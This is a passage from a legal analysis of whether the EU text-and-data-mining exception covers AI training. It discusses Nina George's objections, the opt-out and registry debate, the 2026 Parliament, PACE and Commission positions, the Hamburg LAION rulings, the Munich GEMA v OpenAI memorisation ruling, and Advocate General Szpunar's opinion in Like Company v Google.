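Bersh's main objection is to having an opt-out at all. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention provides that the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality", which is why nobody has to register a novel to own the copyright in it. Under Article 4, an author who does nothing loses the right to stop copying for TDM. Bersh considers this a formality that comes in at the back end, after the right has arisen. In July 2023, 24 American creators' groups, including the Authors Guild, asked their government to press the EU to comply with the convention. (Strictly speaking, the ban protects foreign authors, so a German novelist could not invoke it in Germany, though states seldom treat their own authors worse.)

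The reply, which Bersh discusses with reference to the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, starts from the three-step test. If an exception passes the test, the Berne Convention allows a state to permit the copying without giving authors any say. In that case, an opt-out gives authors more than the treaty requires, so it can hardly violate the treaty.

Bersh answers that Article 4 fails the first step because it is not a "special case". A World Trade Organization panel ruling on American exceptions for playing music in bars and shops rejected one that benefited 27 to 72 per cent of establishments, depending on their type, and accepted one that benefited 13.5 to 18 per cent. Bersh argues that Article 4 benefits 100 per cent of TDM developers.

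I don't think that way of counting works, because it would condemn almost any exception. The right to quote, for example, also benefits 100 per cent of the people who quote. The panel compared the businesses that qualified with all businesses of the same type, whereas Bersh compares TDM developers with themselves. The argument about formalities also adds little. Article 4 breaches Berne if it fails the three-step test, with or without an opt-out, and if it passes, the opt-out is extra protection that Berne doesn't require. Bersh doesn't help George's main case either, because Bersh assumes that Article 4 covers the development of large language models.

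### The registry

Many who share George's practical complaints want a central register of opt-outs. The EUIPO's researchers see a role for public authorities in running linked databases. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of that name, told the Commission much the same in October 2026. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) says, much as George does in her speech, that there is no agreed standard and that crawlers do not respect the existing tools. It adds that people who want to comply find it hard to determine a work's copyright status. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry.

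The Commission said in its reply to Parliament that it was finishing a study of such a registry. Software would recognise a work by a digital fingerprint of its content, so the registry could identify an unmarked copy from a library. The Commission says the registry would complement other ways of opting out and promises not to circumvent the Berne Convention, which bars making copyright protection depend on formalities such as compulsory registration.

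The European Writers' Council (EWC) will not accept a registry at the EUIPO. In its *EWC Analysis of the adopted EP resolution* (2026), it warns that a technical hurdle could undermine a work's protection. This fear has some basis, because Axel Voss wrote in the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* that only content with an opt-out or an entry in the register could still be protected from this use. Yet the ISCC declarations that the EWC recommends are also stored in a database of registered works. The two positions are consistent if registration is an optional way to prove a refusal and never a condition of protection. Even then, authors who said nothing would still be treated as having given permission, which is what George objects to most.

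### Consent and 60,000 per book

George's rule that only "yes" means yes would require developers to ask authors first. Unmarked files would be off limits, which would deal with the cost to authors, the old books and the missing standard. But developers who ignore opt-outs could also use books without permission, so the EWC wants developers to document which titles they used, where they got them and when.

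The work of finding out would move to developers, who would have to trace millions of rightholders. Bersh thinks this would be burdensome and might drive developers out of the EU. Voluntary collective licences would reduce the work, but the EWC reports from surveys of its members that at least half of authors do not want generative AI to use their books at all. If that is right, even an efficient licensing market would leave developers without a large share of recent literature. George would presumably accept that result, since a right to refuse means little if authors may not use it.

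George told Tsimitakis that developers should pay a licence fee for the works and working time they have already used, and compensation for the harm that AI output does to the market and to society. Her example of harm to society is translators who lose work and can no longer pay into pension schemes. She named "60,000 per book as a minimum per working hour" as a starting figure. The wording is unclear and omits the currency, but she had just mentioned books that take 1,000 working hours, so she probably means 60 an hour, presumably in euros.

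At that rate, the 194,000 titles that Bensimon and George say researchers have identified in training collections would cost nearly 12 billion. As an opening bid, this figure is easy to explain, but it is a weak measure of damage because the hours spent writing a novel do not measure what a developer gained from it or what a licence would have cost. Payment for past use also cannot restore the choice of an author who would have refused.

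### What lawmakers did in 2026

Parliament adopted its resolution in March. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which has members from 46 countries, followed on 23 April with *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026). Neither text is binding. The table compares both texts, and the Commission's reply to Parliament, with the main demands of George and the EWC.

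| Demand | European Parliament | PACE | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that the TDM exceptions do not cover training | Asks for swift clarification | Yes, in national laws | No, awaits the EU Court of Justice |
| Prior consent | Authors free to license or refuse, but through better opt-outs | Follows if the exceptions do not apply | No, supports better opt-outs |
| Payment for past use | Asks the Commission to look for a solution | No specific demand | No commitment |
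| Voluntary licensing only | Yes | Doubtful, because of compulsory arbitration | Will explore measures to facilitate licences |
| A list of the works used | Yes, item by item | Yes, disclosure of training data | A summary, perhaps with further mechanisms |

Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions. The EWC's vice-president, Maïa Bensimon, said she had never seen an EU paper so clearly on authors' side as the final draft. That is fair on licensing and transparency, but Parliament only partly supported authors on the opt-out. Members called the current systems "often impractical" but only asked the Commission to consider improving them.

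Voss's explanatory statement proposed a fee for past use of 5 to 7 per cent of turnover. The EWC also attributes this fee to the resolution, but the adopted text does not include it and opposes any global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. The EWC puts the fee at about 420 million euros, which it considers too little. At George's rate, that would pay for 7,000 books.

PACE is the only one of the three to meet George's central demand. In the European Writers' Council's *Council of Europe says “Yes to Authors’ Rights* (2026), she praises the Council of Europe as "independent of decision-makers in Brussels". That independence is also the resolution's weakness, because EU countries must provide the exception in Article 4 and could not exclude training by national law if the Court of Justice held that Article 4 covers it. The rapporteur, Jensen (2026), was more careful in his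 explanatory memorandum. He reported that academics were discussing whether the exceptions apply, and argued that they would protect authors badly if they did.

George should worry about the PACE resolution's recommendation of binding arbitration at one party's request when the other has refused to negotiate. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator normally picks one side's last offer. Unless lawmakers exempted authors who do not want to license their work at all, a developer could use the procedure to force them to license it at the price the arbitrator picks. The EWC's statement welcoming the resolution does not mention this recommendation.

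The Commission can propose a change in the law, but it has promised George the least. In its reply, it assumes that developers may mine works whose rightholders have not opted out, though it also says it will explore whether copyright law needs adjusting. In autumn 2026 it held a consultation on copyright, creativity and innovation. In response, Creative Commons asked for a broader research exception and for a levy that would fund open information without creating a right to remuneration. The critics agree that the opt-out does not work but disagree about whether to repair or abolish it, so the Commission has to choose between them.

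## What have the courts said, and how has the Hamburg LAION ruling been used?

The Commission is waiting for the EU Court of Justice to rule on whether Article 4 covers training. National courts have already addressed parts of the question, and the best-known case is about a single photograph.

### One photograph among 5.85 billion

Robert Kneschke is a stock photographer from Berlin. In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, downloaded one of his pictures while building LAION-5B, a free dataset that developers can use to train image generators. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying the picture for such datasets.

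The dataset itself contains no pictures. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, a commentary with a translation of the judgment, gives the steps by which LAION made it:

1. LAION took an existing list of web addresses of images, with a description of each image.
2. It downloaded the image at each address.
3. It used software to compare each image with its description and threw out pairs that matched badly.
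4. It entered the addresses and descriptions of the remaining pairs in the new dataset.

Kneschke's picture passed the check. LAION had copied a preview version with the stock agency's watermark, and the parties disagreed about whether LAION later deleted the file.

Much of Kneschke's case resembled George's argument. He argued that neither the European nor the German legislator had such a use "in mind", that mining uncovers information hidden in data without using the creative content, and that mass training would produce substitutes for authors' work, contrary to the three-step test. He also submitted the study by Dornis and Stober as an exhibit, and the judges cited it three weeks after its presentation in Brussels.

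The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the picture without the necessary consent, but that the research exception in section 60d allowed this. The court said research includes preparatory work such as building a dataset, if the aim is to gain knowledge later. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, regardless of how companies then used it. Rightholders cannot opt out of section 60d, so the exception was enough to decide the case.

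The judges still discussed section 44b, the German version of Article 4. They considered the download to be text and data mining, because checking whether a caption fits a picture yields information about a correlation. They declined Kneschke's request to read the exception more narrowly than its wording, in line with its supposed purpose. They also doubted that Dornis and Stober's distinction between semantics and syntax was convincing. But they expressly left open whether section 44b covers "the training of artificial intelligence in its entirety".

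The last of these remarks concerned the opt-out. Since at least January 2021, the stock agency's website had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION objected that the agency could not have meant this clause as a reservation under a provision that was not yet in force. The judges still saw some evidence of an effective reservation, and suggested that a sentence in ordinary language could be machine-readable.

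The Hamburg ruling weakens George's argument about lawmakers' intent, since the judges heard that argument from someone else and were not persuaded. It does much less damage to her claim that training is not mining. George and Hansen wrote that real text mining begins with a question, and LAION was asking whether a description fit an image. A court can therefore accept LAION's download as mining and still hold that training is something else.

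LAION's use of pictures also differs from training a language model on novels. LAION needed each picture only for the check, and after that a web address was enough for its dataset. A developer who trains a language model on books has to keep the full text until training ends. The Hamburg reasoning might cover a developer who sorts e-books by language or removes duplicates, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may then train on them.

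### A narrow ruling with a wide reputation

George does not appear to have commented publicly on the LAION ruling. Others have often described it as broader than it is. One editorial headnote to the translated judgment states that the TDM exceptions do not exclude copying for machine learning training, although Pesch notes in the introduction that the decision concerns only dataset preparation. The law firm Bird & Bird titled its piece *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, but neither Hamburg court decided that AI training was permitted.

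Defenders of the exception, such as Open Future, can fairly cite the ruling against the view that Article 4 has nothing to do with AI, because the judges applied the definition of TDM to a dataset made for AI. Rightholders can cite the questions it leaves open and its remark on opt-outs in ordinary language. Opting out with a sentence in a website's terms would cost almost nothing compared with reissuing every e-book file. The ruling contains no binding statement on section 44b.

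### The appeal in Hamburg

Kneschke lost again before the Hamburg Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), from the picture industry association CEPIC, reproduces a summary of the Hamburg court's reasoning written by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

The appeal judges applied both exceptions, so their reading of section 44b is part of the reasons for the decision. They too regarded the comparison of picture and caption as TDM, so they considered it irrelevant whether any later training of a generative model would also qualify. They found the three-step test satisfied because the copying did not unduly harm Kneschke's interests.

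They departed from the first ruling on the opt-out, finding that the agency's sentence was not machine-readable because Kneschke had not shown that software available in the second half of 2021 could read it as a reservation. According to Bird & Bird, the sentence appeared in the website's source code as well as its terms of service. Crawlers could easily find the words, but they also had to be able to act on them.

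Lawyers disagree about what a reservation is for. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* calls the two readings communication, where the rightholder has to express a refusal that a reader can understand, and code, where the rightholder has to supply a signal that a program can follow. The appeal judges were closer to the code reading, but they based their answer on the technology available in 2021. Software now reads ordinary language far better, so an author who writes "no AI training" on a website today might succeed where Kneschke failed.

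The author would still have to prove what crawlers could understand at the time of the download, and authors rarely know when a download took place. This supports George's complaint that the opt-out does not work for authors. The reasoning on research is worse for her argument because it leaves authors no way to opt out. The judges held that LAION keeps its status as a research organisation even if commercial developers use its dataset, since open access to results is part of the open-source approach.

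The appeal court allowed a further appeal, as heise online's *AI Training* notes, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an agency report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case was only about the dataset and that later use for training did not matter. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining data, because mining requires large quantities of data and LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining.

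Kneschke's new argument looks weak under German law, because section 44b defines TDM as the analysis of "one or more" works. But Koch also said that the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU Court of Justice. The news site Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reported on 23 November that the court would rule on 17 December. Even a final judgment would not answer George's main question if the judges rule only on the dataset.

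### Song lyrics inside a model

The Munich Regional Court came closer to addressing that question in November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced protected song lyrics. The case therefore concerned text and what remains in a model after training.

According to the editorial headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's database of laws and judgments, the court reasoned that memorised lyrics are a reproduction because the model fixes them physically and a user can make them perceptible again. This applies even though the text has been broken up into parameters, and GEMA did not have to point to a distinct file inside the model. The court also held OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT produced. A user who provokes the output of a text may become responsible instead, but a simple prompt is not enough.

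Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model often gave probabilities close to 100 per cent to the next tokens (words or fragments of words) of memorised text. A model that had learned only the general patterns of songs would be very unlikely to reproduce a chorus by chance, because the probabilities multiply across tokens. If a model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 99 per cent, it will produce the whole passage about 78 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the chance falls to about one in 34 million.

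OpenAI relied on section 44b. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes to assemble training material, but held that it does not cover reproductions that arise during training itself, because these do more than prepare an analysis. A memorised text stays in the model and serves no further mining. Mondaq also reports that the judges distinguished the LAION case, which makes sense, since nobody had accused LAION of storing Kneschke's picture in a model.

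The legal commentator Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the Munich judges mistook statistics for copies. In his view, a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. He points out that the High Court of England and Wales found no stored copies of Getty's photographs in the image generator Stable Diffusion. He also proposes a defence for the appeal, under an older EU exception for works included incidentally in other material. The judges rejected this defence because they thought the other material must itself be a work, but the exception uses only the word "material".

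That last point is serious, but Wyczik's argument from storage capacity is less convincing. He cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, and infers that they cannot hold entire works verbatim. However, a 100,000-word novel takes up roughly 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes could hold about 750 of them. The estimate shows that a model cannot memorise everything it was trained on. One has to test whether it has memorised a particular lyric, and GEMA's evidence came from such tests.

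This ruling is the most helpful so far for George's claim that training is not mining, but it supports her only partly. The judges treated assembling the corpus, the first large act of copying, as covered by the exception, which George disputes. They found infringement at a later stage, for works that the model can reproduce. Because models memorise repeated text more easily, a songwriter with a hit has a much better case than a novelist whose book rarely appears online. The ruling supports requiring a licence where memorisation is proven, but George wants one for every book.

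Gesetze Bayern lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court but gives no date for the decision. On 31 July 2026, in LG München I (2026), the Regional Court ordered another developer not to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth in the United States to train a music-generating model without the claimant's consent. The order is attractive to authors because it concerns training itself. But Article 4 is an exception to European rights, so we may learn little about it from a ban on copying in the United States.

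### The first case in Luxembourg

The EU Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI from a court in Budapest. The Hungarian online news publisher Like Company sued Google over answers that the chatbot Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024. The company gave one example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Gemini, when asked for a summary, added a 25-metre pool and a public controversy that were not in the article.

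The case was poorly suited to a ruling on training. Like Company relied on the separate right that the DSM Directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and told the Court that it was not claiming copyright in the articles. Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society urged the Court to be cautious and called the reference "factually murky". Still, two of the four questions were about training, and an answer would have mattered to novelists too, because Article 4 applies to copyright as well as to the press publishers' right.

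According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 to declare both training questions inadmissible. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception as a rule permits the use of protected works to train a large language model.

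The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) first concludes, in agreement with George, that using works for training involves reproducing them. Szpunar then interprets the exception by its text, context and purpose. This method gave George's argument about intent its best chance, but he concludes that the exception includes training. Finally, he applies the three-step test and finds a special case, no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

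*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists Szpunar's claims about markets, several of which bear on the three-step test. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing income. Rosati relied on these facts in The IPKat when she argued that no exception could cover all AI training. But Szpunar also writes that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such and that individual licences would be costly to negotiate. He agrees with Rosati that a market exists but sides with Senftleben on the result. He also considers that a tariff may be better than individual deals where negotiating is expensive, which is close to the compulsory payment that George rejects.

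Schrepel, a competition law scholar, counts 34 such claims and finds that 18 have no source. None of them cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel does not say the claims are wrong, and calls several standard. The criticism is sharpest for the claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots. Szpunar himself notes that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may become harder to find. Schrepel is writing about articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, not about training. But authors can face the same choice between being found and being copied, so George could use the point against the idea that a right to object gives them bargaining power.

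Szpunar does set limits on training. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books), or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's signal for website owners who do not want their pages used for its AI models, as suitable ways to opt out. An opt-out in a website's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

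This last condition is consistent with both Hamburg rulings. The first court thought ordinary language could be machine-readable, and the second held that Kneschke had not proved that it was in 2021. Both can be right if the test is what crawlers can reliably understand at the time. That test would favour authors more as AI improves. Common standards may also help. Cornelißen mentions a new robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Szpunar points to the AI Act's training summaries as a way to check whether developers comply, but these are of little use to book authors.

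The opinion is the most serious setback yet for George's reading of Article 4, though it supports her on pirated books. Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. George might welcome this, but under Article 4 a developer does not need the publisher's agreement.

The judges are deliberating and have not set a date for their judgment. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind them, so they could still take up the training questions and answer them differently. If they follow his advice, they will rule only on chatbot answers, and the Commission will have to keep waiting for a ruling on training or decide for itself.
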